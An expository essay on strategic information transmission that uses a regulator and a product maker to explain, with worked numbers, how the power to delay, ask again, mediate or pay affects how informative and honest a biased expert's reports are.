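# Whether a decision-maker's power to delay and ask again makes reports more honest

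## Why a biased expert shades the truth, and what counts as an honest report

Decision-makers often depend on a report from someone who knows the facts better than they do and who wants a different decision. A drug regulator reads trial results that the manufacturer compiled, a securities regulator reads accounts that the company's managers drew up, and governments have begun to ask AI companies how dangerous their systems are. Economists have studied this kind of reporting since the early 1980s, calling it strategic information transmission. Their basic model allows one report and an immediate decision, but a real regulator can usually delay the decision, ask again and look for her own evidence. These extra powers sometimes make the reports she gets more honest, sometimes change nothing, and sometimes make the reports worse.

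Suppose a regulator has to decide how freely a company may sell a new product. The company has tested the product and knows how safe it is, but the regulator does not know. She can decide today based on what the company tells her, ask another question, or wait. The company would accept tight restrictions on a product it knew to be dangerous, but at every level of safety it wants somewhat looser restrictions than she would choose if she knew what it knows.

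In the theory, the maker is the sender, the regulator is the receiver, and the fact known only to the maker is the state. A type is the sender in a given state, so "type 0.3" is the maker that knows the state is 0.3. The maker's bias is the gap between the decision it wants and the one the regulator would make if she knew the state. The maker's words are cheap talk if sending them carries no expense or penalty, they bind nobody, and the regulator can't verify them when she hears them.

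### The model, worked for a bias of one tenth

The usual starting point is Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Their sender learns the state and sends a message, and the receiver then takes a decision that settles how well both of them do. The simplest version, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through for graduate students at MIT, makes the state a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Let 0 stand for a product that the regulator would ban and 1 for one that she would leave unrestricted. Her decision is also a number on that scale, and the losses are:

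- receiver's loss = (decision − state)²
- sender's loss = (decision − state − b)²

Here b is the bias. Squaring the distance means that large mistakes hurt much more than small ones, for both sides.

When b = 1/10, type 0.5 wants a decision of 0.6, so it would report 0.6 if the regulator believed any exact figure the maker gave her. She would learn to subtract a tenth, and type 0.5 would then report 0.7. These adjustments would never settle. If every type sent its own message, she would work out the state exactly and set her decision equal to it, and every type except the highest would then do better by sending the message of a slightly safer product.

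A vaguer report can still be honest. Suppose the maker says only whether the state is below or above 0.3. A regulator who hears "below" knows that the state is between 0 and 0.3, so her best decision is the midpoint, 0.15. If she hears "above", her best decision is 0.65. When the state is 0.3, the maker wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either decision, so it has no reason to prefer one message to the other. It prefers 0.15 when the state is below 0.3 and 0.65 when the state is above, so it never gains by lying.

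The regulator's expected loss is then 37/1200, or about 0.0308. With no report, she would choose 0.5 every time and lose 1/12 on average, about 0.0833, so even a biased maker's crude one-word report removes more than 60 per cent of her loss. Most of the remaining loss comes from the favourable message. Her expected loss is 0.0075 after "below" and 0.0408 after "above", because "above" covers a much longer stretch of the scale. The maker can be fairly precise when it admits to a problem, but it has to stay vague when it claims that the product is good, or the claim won't be credible.

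Makers would exaggerate if reports had more than two grades. If there are three grades, with cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.65, a regulator who believes them decides on 0.15, 0.475 and 0.825. A maker of type 0.6 belongs in the middle grade but wants a decision of 0.7, which is nearer to 0.825 than to 0.475, so it claims the top grade. Every maker above 0.55 does the same, and those between 0.2125 and 0.3 move up from the bottom grade to the middle one. The regulator realises that each grade now covers worse products than its cut-offs imply and lowers her decisions, which leads more makers to move up. After seven rounds, no maker uses the bottom grade, and the middle and top grades settle towards the old two-way split at 0.3.

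This drift towards the top of the scale also occurs more generally. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) studied senders and receivers who both respect the order of the messages, so that a safer product never gets a lower grade. Under a technical condition that the uniform example meets, they proved that step-by-step adjustment leads to the most informative equilibrium, and that a sender who wants higher decisions ends up using only the highest messages.

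How many grades can survive depends on the bias. The type at each cut-off must be indifferent between the decisions on either side of it, and Wolitzky reduces this to one equation for the cut-offs, written a(0), a(1) and so on up the scale:

a(n+1) = 2a(n) − a(n−1) + 4b

In words, each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals these extra lengths add up to 2N(N−1)b. The scale has length 1, and the lowest interval needs some length of its own, so N intervals are possible only if

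2N(N−1)b < 1.

At b = 1/10 two intervals use up 0.4 of the scale, which leaves room. Three would need 1.2. The same arithmetic gives the best possible report at other levels of bias:

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cut-offs | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

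When b is 1/4 or more, she learns nothing from what the maker says, even though they still agree that safer products deserve looser rules.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that under their standard assumptions every equilibrium has this interval form. In a *Corrigendum* to that paper, Kono and Kandori (2021) identified incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

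The result depends on a few features of the set-up, including the maker's ability to shade its figure by as little as it likes. Wolitzky compares a version with only four possible states, spaced a quarter apart. With a bias of 3/16, type 0 would pass itself off as type 1/4, and full honesty fails. With a bias of 1/10 it would not, because the decision it wants, 0.1, is closer to 0 than to 0.25. So if the facts come in coarse steps, a mildly biased maker may have no lie small enough to be worth telling, but with fine enough steps it would again gain from lying.

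Another feature is the single scale. Wolitzky also describes a seller with two goods who wants a sale and does not care which good the buyer takes. The seller has no credibility on the value of either good alone, but it can truthfully say which is better, since it gains nothing by naming the wrong one. In his example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a regulator who cannot trust a maker to say how dangerous its product is might still learn which of two hazards is worse. The example is somewhat fragile. Wolitzky points out that if the seller's tastes differed slightly from what the model assumes, its messages might follow those tastes instead of the facts.

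When states and decisions have no natural order, the simple formulas also no longer apply. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that for such problems it is NP-hard (computationally intractable, as far as anyone knows) even to determine whether some equilibrium leaves the receiver better off than she would be with no report.

### Equilibrium, babbling and commitment

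In an equilibrium of these games, the maker sends the message that serves it best given how the regulator will respond, the regulator takes the decision that serves her best given her beliefs, and her beliefs fit the maker's behaviour. For example, if only makers above 0.3 use a certain phrase, she believes on hearing it that the state is above 0.3. In the two-word equilibrium, the types below 0.3 pool, meaning that they all send the same message, and the types above 0.3 pool on the other message. Types separate when each sends a different message.

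The model always has at least one other equilibrium, which economists call babbling. The maker's words have no connection with the state, and the regulator ignores them. The maker has no reason to choose words carefully if she ignores them, and she is right to ignore them if they are random. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi 2018), a survey of the field, describes this low expectation as self-fulfilling. At b = 1/10, the only equilibrium outcomes are babbling and the two-word report, and which one a regulator gets depends partly on what both sides expect. Anyone who claims that a new power "makes reports more honest" therefore has to specify which equilibria they are comparing. Researchers usually compare the most informative equilibrium without the power to the most informative one with it.

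With quadratic losses, the two sides agree on the ranking because the maker's expected loss is the regulator's plus b². At b = 1/10, the maker loses about 0.0933 under babbling and 0.0408 with the two-word report, but would lose only 0.01 if the regulator always knew the exact state. So, averaged over all states, the maker would also like her to know the truth. But it cannot credibly report the exact state, because in each particular state it is tempted to push the figure up a little, and she knows that.

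Commitment, the ability to bind oneself in advance to a later action, would solve this problem, but the basic model gives it to neither side. If the regulator could commit to grant whatever restrictions the maker asked for, the maker would ask for the state plus 0.1. Her expected loss would be just under 0.01, less than a third of what she loses by listening and then deciding for herself. But once the maker has asked for 0.6, she can infer that the state is 0.5, and she would rather choose 0.5. If she can break her promise she will, and the maker will expect that. Wolitzky makes the general point that more outcomes become possible when either the receiver or the sender can commit to a rule. The power to delay and ask again can weaken commitment, since a receiver who is always free to ask another question may find it hard to promise that she won't.

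### Three senses of honesty

People who want "more honest" reports may want the words to be literally true, or to be informative, or they may want the sender to hold nothing back. A report can easily meet one of these standards without meeting another.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines honesty in the literal sense. He assumes that messages have accepted meanings, such as "the state lies between 0.3 and 1". A message is true if the set of states it names includes the actual state, and a lie if it doesn't. It is the whole truth if it names only the actual state. These definitions don't depend on the speaker's intentions or the listener's beliefs. A strategy is honest if every message in it is true, and completely honest if every message is the whole truth.

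A literally true report can be worthless. A maker who always announces that safety lies somewhere between 0 and 1 never lies, but the regulator learns nothing. False reports can also be as informative as true ones. If every maker below 0.3 announces "0.8" and every maker above it announces "1.0", nearly all of these statements are lies. A regulator who knows the habit still decides on 0.15 and 0.65, exactly as she did when the makers spoke truthfully, and her expected loss is still 37/1200. Sobel shows that one can relabel the messages of any cheap-talk equilibrium in this way without changing who gets which decision. His everyday example is puffery, the inflated claim of a seller or a letter of recommendation, which is a lie but deceives nobody because the audience fully discounts it.

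In his terms, a message deceives if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The maker of a safe product always says "safe", and the maker of a dangerous one says "safe" half the time. On hearing "safe", the regulator puts the chance of danger at one third. If the product is in fact dangerous, she has been deceived, because hearing "dangerous" would have made her certain of the truth. She is deceived even though she understands the maker's strategy and draws the correct inference from it.

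The two-word report on the 0-to-1 scale involves neither lying nor deception when the makers use the words in their accepted sense. Sobel proves that any equilibrium of the Crawford-Sobel model can work with truthful messages, and can also work without deception, but that no equilibrium is completely honest. A maker at 0.31 who says "above 0.3" is telling the truth, but the regulator then chooses 0.65, which is 0.34 too lenient. No rule against false statements would prevent a biased expert from doing this damage.

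The informative sense of honesty matters most for the regulator's decision, because her expected loss in the model depends only on how much uncertainty the report leaves her with. Courts and the public may well care more about literal truth. An intervention can easily improve one without changing the other. For example, a penalty for false statements might change a report of "1.0" to "above 0.3" while the regulator learns no more than she did before. A study that counts false statements and one that measures how well reports track the facts could therefore correctly reach different conclusions about the same policy.

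When the maker has documents or test results, whether it discloses all of them is a separate question. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. It studies the case in between, where the sender can lie but lying lowers the sender's payoff. When evidence is verifiable, the main way to mislead is to withhold it. Sobel counts partial disclosure as deceptive when full disclosure was possible.

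### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that people are more truthful than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had subjects play a simplified version of the game with few states, and varied how far the two players' preferences diverged. Less information got through as preferences moved apart, as the theory predicts. But the senders' messages revealed more about the true state than the most informative equilibrium permits, and the receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Average payoffs were nevertheless very close to the equilibrium values.

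Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated a later five-state version of the experiment in Taiwan and added a simpler one with three states. They found similar overcommunication with five states, but behaviour with three states was closer to equilibrium. This fits the explanation both teams explored, which is that people's reasoning is limited. On this account, some senders tell the truth, others exaggerate by the amount that would fool a trusting receiver, and a few think a step or two further. The three-grade report above took seven rounds of mutual adjustment to collapse, so people who stop after two rounds will still use all three grades, and their reports will still carry information that the equilibrium rules out.

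It is unclear how far this carries over to regulation. A company whose lawyers have dealt with the same agency for twenty years has far more practice than a laboratory subject and more at stake, so the equilibrium may be a better guide to its behaviour. If the extra truthfulness persists, though, a regulator's first reports will be more honest than the model predicts. She then has less to gain from asking again, and perhaps something to lose if repeated questions teach the company to think further ahead.

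### Four powers that usually come together

The 1982 model leaves out time. Valsecchi lists changes to it that let more information through, among them a conversation before the decision, repeated dealings and a second expert, and remarks that the work on multiple experts ignores the cost of a delayed decision. A regulator who can say "not yet" has at least four distinct powers, and each works on the maker in its own way:

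- She can ask again. The maker's bias is the same at the second question as at the first, so whatever changes has to come from what each side expects the other to do next. A maker who foresees a second question will answer the first one with that in mind.
- She can make the maker wait. Waiting costs the maker sales. If it costs the maker of a dangerous product more than the maker of a safe one, or less, then willingness to wait is itself a signal, and the talk is no longer entirely cheap.
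- She can choose the date of action. Sometimes the whole decision is about timing, as with the day on which a product may go on sale. Time runs only forwards, so she can still postpone a release that has not happened, while a date that has passed is gone.
- She can gain new evidence in the meantime, from tests of her own or from accidents elsewhere.

The last of these may not be a pure gain. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) gave the receiver in the Crawford-Sobel model her own imperfect signal about the state, and found that with quadratic losses this can make the sender's report less informative. The regulator is then better off overall only if her own evidence is worth more than the information the maker has stopped sharing.

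The four powers are hard to separate in practice. When a regulator sends a letter of further questions and refuses to decide until the answers arrive, she repeats her question, delays the maker's sales, moves the date of the decision and gives herself time to run tests. If the maker's next report is better, any of the four could be the reason.

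## When asking again changes nothing, and when a conversation helps

The power to ask again is the easiest of the regulator's four powers to study on its own. Suppose neither side loses anything by waiting, no new evidence will arrive, and the regulator can ask as many questions as she likes before she decides.

### Why a string of answers is one long answer

If the regulator can learn only from what the maker says, extra questions add nothing. Suppose she asks three yes-or-no questions and bases her decision on the whole list of answers. There are eight possible lists, and the maker can work out which decision will follow from each, so it may as well choose a list at the start and send it in a single letter. Any equilibrium with three rounds therefore has an equivalent with one round, in which each list is a single message, sent by the same types and leading the regulator to the same conclusion.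 This holds even when questions depend on earlier answers, because the maker can foresee those questions too. Sadakane (2017), in *Multistage Information Transmission with Voluntary Monetary Transfer*, notes that extra rounds of one-sided talk leave the equilibria of the Crawford-Sobel model unchanged. At b = 1/10, ten rounds of questions still give the regulator at best the two-way split at 0.3 and an expected loss of 37/1200.

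A follow-up question doesn't help here because a maker that expects it will change its first answer. The second answer would be honest only if the question were unexpected. In that case, a maker that had truthfully said "above 0.3" could also say credibly whether the state is above 0.45, and the regulator would then choose 0.375 or 0.725. But consider type 0.25, which wants a decision of 0.35. Without a follow-up, it says "below" and accepts 0.15, because the alternative is 0.65. With one, "above" can lead to 0.375, which is close to the 0.35 it wants, so it says "above". Every type between 0.1625 and 0.3 does the same.

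### When every maker wants the same reply

The maker in this example prefers tight restrictions to none if its product is dangerous, but some companies want the loosest possible treatment however dangerous their product is. Even the first report from such a company is uninformative, because the company sends whichever message brings the loosest treatment, regardless of the danger.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, extend this argument to several rounds. In their model, members of two hostile groups meet, and each decides whether to fight. The sender may be a normal type, which would keep the peace if it felt sure enough of the other side, or a bad type, which always fights. Both types do better when the receiver is more likely to hold back. If two possible conversations led to different chances of her holding back, every type would steer towards the one with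 the higher chance, and the other would never take place. They conclude that talk alone carries no information in this setting, and a lemma in their appendix extends this result to any finite number of further rounds.

The proof compares final replies one at a time, which is enough if the sender alone controls where the conversation ends. When the receiver speaks too, the sender may be choosing between gambles, and two types that rank every certain reply alike can still rank gambles differently. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, a bad sender's payoff rises at a constant rate with the chance that the receiver holds back. A normal sender's payoff rises slowly at first and then steeply, so that sender is more willing to take risks. A remark in the same paper suggests that a reply from the receiver could restore some information, which is hard to reconcile with the lemma. The result seems safe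 when only the sender talks, but less so when the receiver can reply.

If the regulator can only approve or reject the product, and every type of maker wants approval, her decision can't depend on how safe the product is, however long she talks to the maker. A gamble is then just a probability of approval, and every type prefers a higher probability. Each type will talk in whatever way gives it the highest probability, so all types end up with the same chance of approval.

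Conversation can also fail to help with yes-or-no decisions when the expert is less one-sided. In *Communication and Binary Decisions*, Malavolti, Loss and Vergé study an expert with no systematic bias who advises on a choice between two options. They find that adding a round of two-way talk does not improve the information that gets through.

### A conversation that may or may not continue

Two-way talk can help when the decision is a point on a scale. *The art of conversation* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) extends the Crawford-Sobel model so that the expert and the decision-maker first meet face to face, and the expert may then report again. The decision-maker has no facts to contribute to the meeting, but she helps create a chance event that determines whether a second report follows.

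Game theorists call the chance event a jointly controlled lottery. For example, the two sides can each name a whole number from 1 to 9 at the same moment, with the result being the remainder when the sum is divided by nine. If either side picks at random, all nine remainders are equally likely whatever the other side does, so neither can change the odds alone.

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, set out the general recipe for Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium. At b = 1/10 it works as follows:

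1. The maker says whether the state is below or above 0.2. At the same moment, both sides name their numbers.
2. If the maker said "below", the regulator chooses 0.1 and the numbers don't matter.
3. If the maker said "above" and the remainder is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the talk ends and she chooses 0.6. This happens with probability 4/9.
4. If the maker said "above" and the remainder is 4 or more, the maker reports again and says whether the state is below or above 0.4. She then chooses 0.3 or 0.7.

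Each decision is the midpoint of the range the decision-maker has just learned, so she has no reason to depart from it. The second report is honest because a sender of type 0.4 wants a decision of 0.5, which is equally far from 0.3 and 0.7.

The first report depends on the lottery. Type 0.2, at the cut-off, wants a decision of 0.3. If it says "below", it gets 0.1 and loses 0.2², or 0.04. If it says "above", it gets exactly what it wants when the talk continues, but it gets 0.6 when the talk ends, and then it loses 0.3², or 0.09. Since 4/9 of 0.09 is 0.04, type 0.2 doesn't mind which it says. For any other type below 0.2, the expected loss from "above" exceeds the loss from "below" by

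(2/3) × (0.2 − state),

so the more dangerous the product, the more its maker has to lose by exaggerating. Makers above 0.2 prefer to say "above".

The cut-off at 0.2 would fail if the maker knew whether a second report would follow. If one always followed, "above" would lead to 0.3 for any maker that wanted it, and all the types between 0.1 and 0.2 would say "above". If one never followed, "above" would always mean 0.6, and the types between 0.2 and 0.25 would rather say "below" and accept 0.1. The maker of a fairly dangerous product is tempted to exaggerate modestly, which a second round would allow, but the chance of no second round deters it, because it would then get much looser restrictions than it wants. This risk matters less to the makers of safer products. A maker of type 0.5 even hopes that there will be no second round, because 0.6 is its favourite decision.

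The maker therefore has to speak before it knows the lottery's outcome. If the numbers came first, the maker would know whether a second report was coming, and the two sides would be playing one of two ordinary games.

Neither side could run the lottery alone. Types 0.2 and 0.5 would each choose the outcome that suited them, and the regulator would always choose to continue, because after hearing "above" she expects a loss of about 0.053 if the talk ends and 0.023 if it goes on. She accepts the end of the talk only because both sides expect any further answers to be uninformative. This equilibrium would break down if she couldn't stop asking and got informative answers whenever she asked.

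### How much the conversation gains

An interval of length L adds L³/12 to the regulator's expected loss, so her loss from the whole conversation is

(1/12) × [0.2³ + (4/9) × 0.8³ + (5/9) × (0.2³ + 0.6³)] = 0.03.

In units of 1/1200, her expected loss is 100 with no report, 37 with the best single report and 36 with the conversation. The first report reduces her loss by 63 units and the second round by 1 more. The maker also gains 1/1200 on average from the second round, because its expected loss is still hers plus b².

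No other way of talking would do better at this level of bias. Goltsman and colleagues compare conversation with mediation, in which a neutral third party hears the maker in private and recommends a decision that the regulator is free to ignore. A mediator can reproduce the outcome of any conversation, so no conversation can do better than the best mediator. They prove that the regulator's expected loss under mediation is at least b(1−b)/3, which is exactly 0.03 at b = 1/10.

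Their proof shows that the outcome for one type, the maker of the most dangerous product, settles how well the regulator does. With every state equally likely and squared losses, the relationship is

receiver's loss = [b(1−b) + loss of type 0] / 3.

Type 0 wants 0.1. In the best single report it gets 0.15, a loss of 0.0025. Dividing that loss by three gives 1/1200, the amount by which the report falls short of the limit. In the conversation, type 0 gets exactly 0.1, so no further gain is possible.

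The best mediator has to add noise, because the maker could withhold information without a mediator's help. Goltsman and colleagues show that a scheme proposed by Blume, Board and Kawamura is optimal. At b = 1/10, their formulas give three grades, with cut-offs at 0.04 and 0.32, and a mediator that ignores the maker's report with probability 1/126 and passes on the lowest grade instead. So few products truly belong in the lowest grade that these rare errors raise the regulator's decision on hearing that grade from 0.02 to 0.1. Makers of very dangerous products can then admit the danger without drawing restrictions much tighter than they want. Krishna and Morgan's lottery achieves the same expected loss without a third party.

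The table compares expected losses at the four levels of bias used earlier. The last column covers arbitration, in which both sides commit to a third party's ruling. Goltsman and colleagues prove that the best arbitrator gives the maker whatever it asks for, up to a ceiling of 1 − b.

| Bias b | One report | Two-round conversation | Best mediator | Best binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
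| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0569 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0697 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |

At low levels of bias, a conversation is barely better for a regulator than a single report. At b = 1/8 it is no better, because the ordinary two-way report already gives type 0 its favourite decision. In every row, a regulator would gain much more from being able to commit to a binding rule than from being able to prolong the conversation. Conversation helps more when the bias is larger. At b = 0.25 a single report is worthless, but two rounds achieve about two thirds of what a mediator could.

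### Larger biases and longer conversations

Above b = 1/8, a conversation with a fixed number of rounds can no longer match the best mediator. To match the mediator, it must give type 0 its favourite decision, b, for certain. The regulator chooses b only if she believes that the state lies between 0 and 2b, so every type up to 2b must accept that decision. Type 2b wants 3b, so a decision of b is 2b away from what it wants. By posing as a safer product, it could get a decision no higher than the midpoint of the remaining range, (1 + 2b)/2, which is 1/2 − 2b away from what it wants. It stays honest only if 2b is no more than 1/2 − 2b, so b can be at most 1/8. Goltsman and colleagues prove this for conversations of any finite length, but couldn't rule out that unlimited talk might do better.

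Krishna and Morgan found a second equilibrium for these larger biases. At b = 1/4, makers between about 0.08 and 0.97 say that their product is ordinary, and the regulator chooses about 0.52. The rest say only that theirs is extreme, not whether it is very dangerous or very safe. A lottery then ends the talk with probability 0.54, and she chooses about 0.30, the average across both extremes. Otherwise the maker says which extreme it is, and she chooses about 0.04 or 0.985. Makers of very dangerous products can be honest at this last stage because the only lie left would bring them almost no restrictions, which they don't want.

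Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, asked whether more rounds would help further. At every step of the conversations they studied, one of the maker's two messages ends the talk, and so does one of the lottery's two results. They proved that for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.354), allowing one more round always improves the best such conversation. In their three-round example at b = 1/4, makers between 0.97 and 0.99 identify themselves one step before the end. Those makers get a slightly lower decision than if the regulator took them for the very safest. A few near 0.97 therefore prefer to call their product ordinary, which raises the decision for ordinary products. That makes "ordinary" too lenient for some makers near 0.08, so they join the very dangerous group. This raises that group's decision, bringing it closer to what type 0 wants.

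Chen and colleagues plot the improvement over two rounds, which is tiny. Even with unlimited talk, it stays below 0.00003 on a scale where a regulator with no report loses 0.0833. They conjecture, but do not prove, that Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium is the best possible with two rounds, and more complicated conversations might do better than theirs. All these results assume that every state is equally likely and that losses are squared distances.

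Conversations of this kind cannot work when the bias b is above 1/√8. When the middle group covers almost the whole scale, the lottery has to end the talk with probability 4b²/(1 − 4b²) to keep the makers at both cut-offs indifferent. That probability reaches 1 at b = 1/√8, so the second report never comes. A mediator could still help up to b = 1/2, but Goltsman and colleagues report that no informative equilibrium without a mediator is known for biases in this range.

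When the bias is below 1/8, two rounds of conversation achieve everything possible, but just above 1/8 each further round still adds a little. Closer agreement therefore doesn't always make a longer conversation more useful, although a smaller bias does allow more grades in a single report.

The general theory of unlimited talk goes back to Forges's job-market example of 1990 and Aumann and Hart's *Long Cheap Talk* of 2003. In Forges's example, as Chen and colleagues describe it, talk with no fixed limit gives results that long but limited talk does not even approach, although the conversation is almost certain to end at some point. They found no such jump in the Crawford-Sobel setting, where payoffs approach those from unlimited talk as conversations get longer. Aumann and Hart characterised everything that long talk can achieve when one side is informed and there are finitely many states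 and decisions. In their account, any such conversation can be broken down into informative messages from the sender that alternate with jointly controlled lotteries. But their method doesn't formally cover a continuous scale, and Chen and colleagues saw no practical way to use it to find the best equilibrium in their own problem. R. Vijay Krishna's *Extended Conversations in Sender-Receiver Games* (2004; not the Krishna of Krishna and Morgan) showed that in finite games that meet a certain geometric condition, an unbounded conversation achieves everything that talk can, so continuing beyond it would add nothing.

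### Paying between rounds

Asking repeatedly can achieve more if the receiver can pay for answers, even without a contract that commits her to paying. Sadakane (2023), in *Multistage information transmission with voluntary monetary transfers*, lets the receiver make a voluntary payment after each message. She would never pay for a single report, because she would already have heard it, but she may have to pay during a longer exchange to get the remaining information.

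Suppose again that b = 1/10, that money is measured in the same units as the regulator's loss, and that the maker cares a tenth as much about the decision as she does. The maker first says whether the state is above or below 0.6. After "above", she pays nothing and chooses 0.8. After "below", she pays 0.01125 and the maker says whether the state is below 0.1. She then chooses 0.05 if the answer is yes and 0.35 if it is no. If she doesn't pay, the maker's second report contains no information about the state.

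The payment compensates the maker for what it gives up by admitting to a lower state. A maker of type 0.6 wants 0.7, and the result is 0.1 away from that if it says "above" and 0.35 away if it says "below". The squared distances differ by 0.1125. A tenth of that is 0.01125, which equals the payment, so type 0.6 is indifferent and lower types prefer to be honest. The regulator pays because the next answer is worth 0.0125 to her. Her expected loss, including the payments, is about 0.0226, compared with 0.03 under the best mediator without money.

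The result depends on the maker holding back some information until the regulator has paid. Sadakane calls the final piece "the last hostage". The maker must be willing to reveal it honestly without further payment, but also able to credibly withhold it by babbling. No equilibrium reveals every state exactly, but with many rounds the maker can reveal states in the middle of the scale almost exactly, while staying vague about those at the top and bottom. Under some conditions, the regulator does even better than she would with the best binding rule in the table.

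However, the sender has to care enough about money. If the maker in the example cared as much about the decision as the regulator does, the regulator would have to pay 0.1125 for an answer worth 0.0125, and she would refuse. Sadakane's examples are police informants and managers inside a firm. A division head who admits that demand for a product is low might receive extra money to rebuild the business, and the chief executive keeps that unwritten promise because she still needs the rest of the forecast. A safety regulator usually can't pay a company for bad news, so she would need another reward that the company values and she can grant between answers.

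## A decision-maker who cannot promise to stop asking

A regulator who is free to ask more will settle for a vague report only if she expects to learn nothing from further answers. That expectation is sometimes implausible. Suppose the maker has admitted that its product has one of two faults, and both sides would gain if she knew which. If she asks, the maker has every reason to tell her, and she to listen. A maker that foresees this exchange may give a different first report.

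In *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, Baliga and Sjöström (2006) worked out what happens when the receiver cannot commit to stop asking. She learns everything in one of their examples, but in another she loses a useful report and learns nothing. Their method builds on an older idea about which unexpected statements a listener should believe.

### When to believe an unexpected claim

Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, assumed that the sender and receiver share a language. The receiver then understands even a statement that she did not expect, and only doubts about the sender's motives can stop her from believing it. Such a statement is called a neologism, and it has the form "my type is in the set S". Let B(S) be her best decision when all she knows is that the type is in S. The claim is credible if:

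- every type in S strictly prefers B(S) to the decision it would otherwise get, and
- no type outside S prefers B(S) to the decision it would otherwise get.

An equilibrium is neologism-proof if there is no credible claim that would upset it.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe the listener as asking herself, "Why would she want me to think that?" In their simplest example, a firm and its new employee both want her to have the job that suits her ability. Babbling is still an equilibrium, but Farrell and Rabin call it absurd. She only needs to say "my ability is high", and the firm should believe her, because she would want it to think so only if it were true.

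The same reasoning can defeat disclosure. In their right-to-silence game, an applicant knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she names it, the firm hires her for that task, and she gets 2 while the firm gets 5. If the firm doesn't know, it does best to hire her as a manager who chooses the task herself, which is worth 3 to each of them. She can reveal the task in equilibrium, but only if the firm treats everything she might say, including "I won't tell you", as naming one of the two tasks. If the firm understands a refusal as a refusal, she does better by not answering, whichever task is worth doing. Asking again would not help the firm, because answering would lower her payoff from 3 to 2.

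Farrell's test is demanding. In the two-way report at a bias of 1/10, "above 0.3" leads to a decision of 0.65. The maker could say instead, "My state is above 0.633." If the regulator believed this, she would choose 0.817. Type 0.633 wants 0.733, halfway between 0.65 and 0.817, so all the safer types would gain from the claim and all the more dangerous ones would lose. The claim is therefore credible, and it breaks the two-way report. In the same way, "above 0.533" breaks babbling. Neither outcome passes, and Farrell showed that in some games no equilibrium does. *Communication-proof equilibria in cheap-talk games* (1995) proposes a rival test that some equilibrium always passes. It calls an equilibrium good if no other good equilibrium can upset it, and bad otherwise.

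Farrell's idea has some laboratory support. In *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, Lai and Lim (2018) found that subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and that the credibility of a neologism predicted how senders departed from an equilibrium. But a shared language matters a lot. In *Fragile meaning* (2024), both players always wanted the same decision but could not be sure that messages with an obvious meaning were available. Equilibria in which receivers ignore the messages fitted their behaviour better than equilibria in which the messages keep their obvious meaning.

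### Claims that survive another question

Baliga and Sjöström point out that Farrell's test assumes the conversation ends with the claim. If the regulator believes "I am a or b" and can then find out which, the maker will not get the decision B({a, b}), so the test has compared the wrong outcomes. They therefore also require a claim to be durable, which they define by starting with the smallest sets:

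1. A credible claim that names a single type is durable, because there is nothing left to ask.
2. A credible claim that names several types is durable if, once the regulator believes it, no narrower claim within the set is both credible and durable.

With finitely many types, one can settle the single types first, then pairs, then groups of three, and so on. An equilibrium must meet two conditions. No credible and durable claim may upset it as a whole, and no such claim may split any group of types that send the same message. The second condition reflects the regulator's temptation to ask for a little more when she has heard the message she expected and is about to act on it.

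### A useful report that a second question destroys

One of the paper's examples is abstract, but its payoffs fit a simple story about a product's maker and a regulator. The product may have fault a or fault b, each of which can be fixed by a particular repair, or it may be of type c, which is dangerous by design and can't be repaired. The regulator thinks the three types equally likely. She can order repair A, repair B or both, or she can restrict sales. In each cell, the maker's payoff comes first and the regulator's second.

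| | Repair A | Repair B | Both repairs | Restrict sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type a | 4, 5 | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Type b | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Type c | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | −1, −1 | 1, 3 |

The maker of a type c product would rather carry out one useless repair and keep selling than have its sales restricted, but two useless repairs would cost it more than the restriction.

If the regulator can ask only one question, the maker is willing to say truthfully whether the product is repairable. She orders both repairs after "repairable" and restricts sales after "not repairable". Types a and b get 2 by telling the truth and would get 1 by lying, while type c gets 1 and would get −1. The regulator's expected payoff is (4 + 4 + 3)/3 = 11/3, or about 3.67. She can't get a more exact report, because if she ordered only one repair after hearing "fault a", type c would claim fault a and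 get 3.

Now suppose she can't promise not to ask again. She hears "repairable", believes it, and could order both repairs for a payoff of 4. But if she asks which fault it is, type a gains by telling the truth, because it gets 4 instead of 2, and type b also gains. Her own payoff rises to 5, so she asks.

Type c can foresee the question, so it now says "repairable" and then "fault a", expecting a payoff of 3. Since every type says "repairable", the word no longer rules out any type. Without information, restricting sales gives her 3, ordering both repairs 7/3, and ordering one repair 2/3. She therefore restricts sales whatever the maker says, and her payoff falls from 11/3 to 3.

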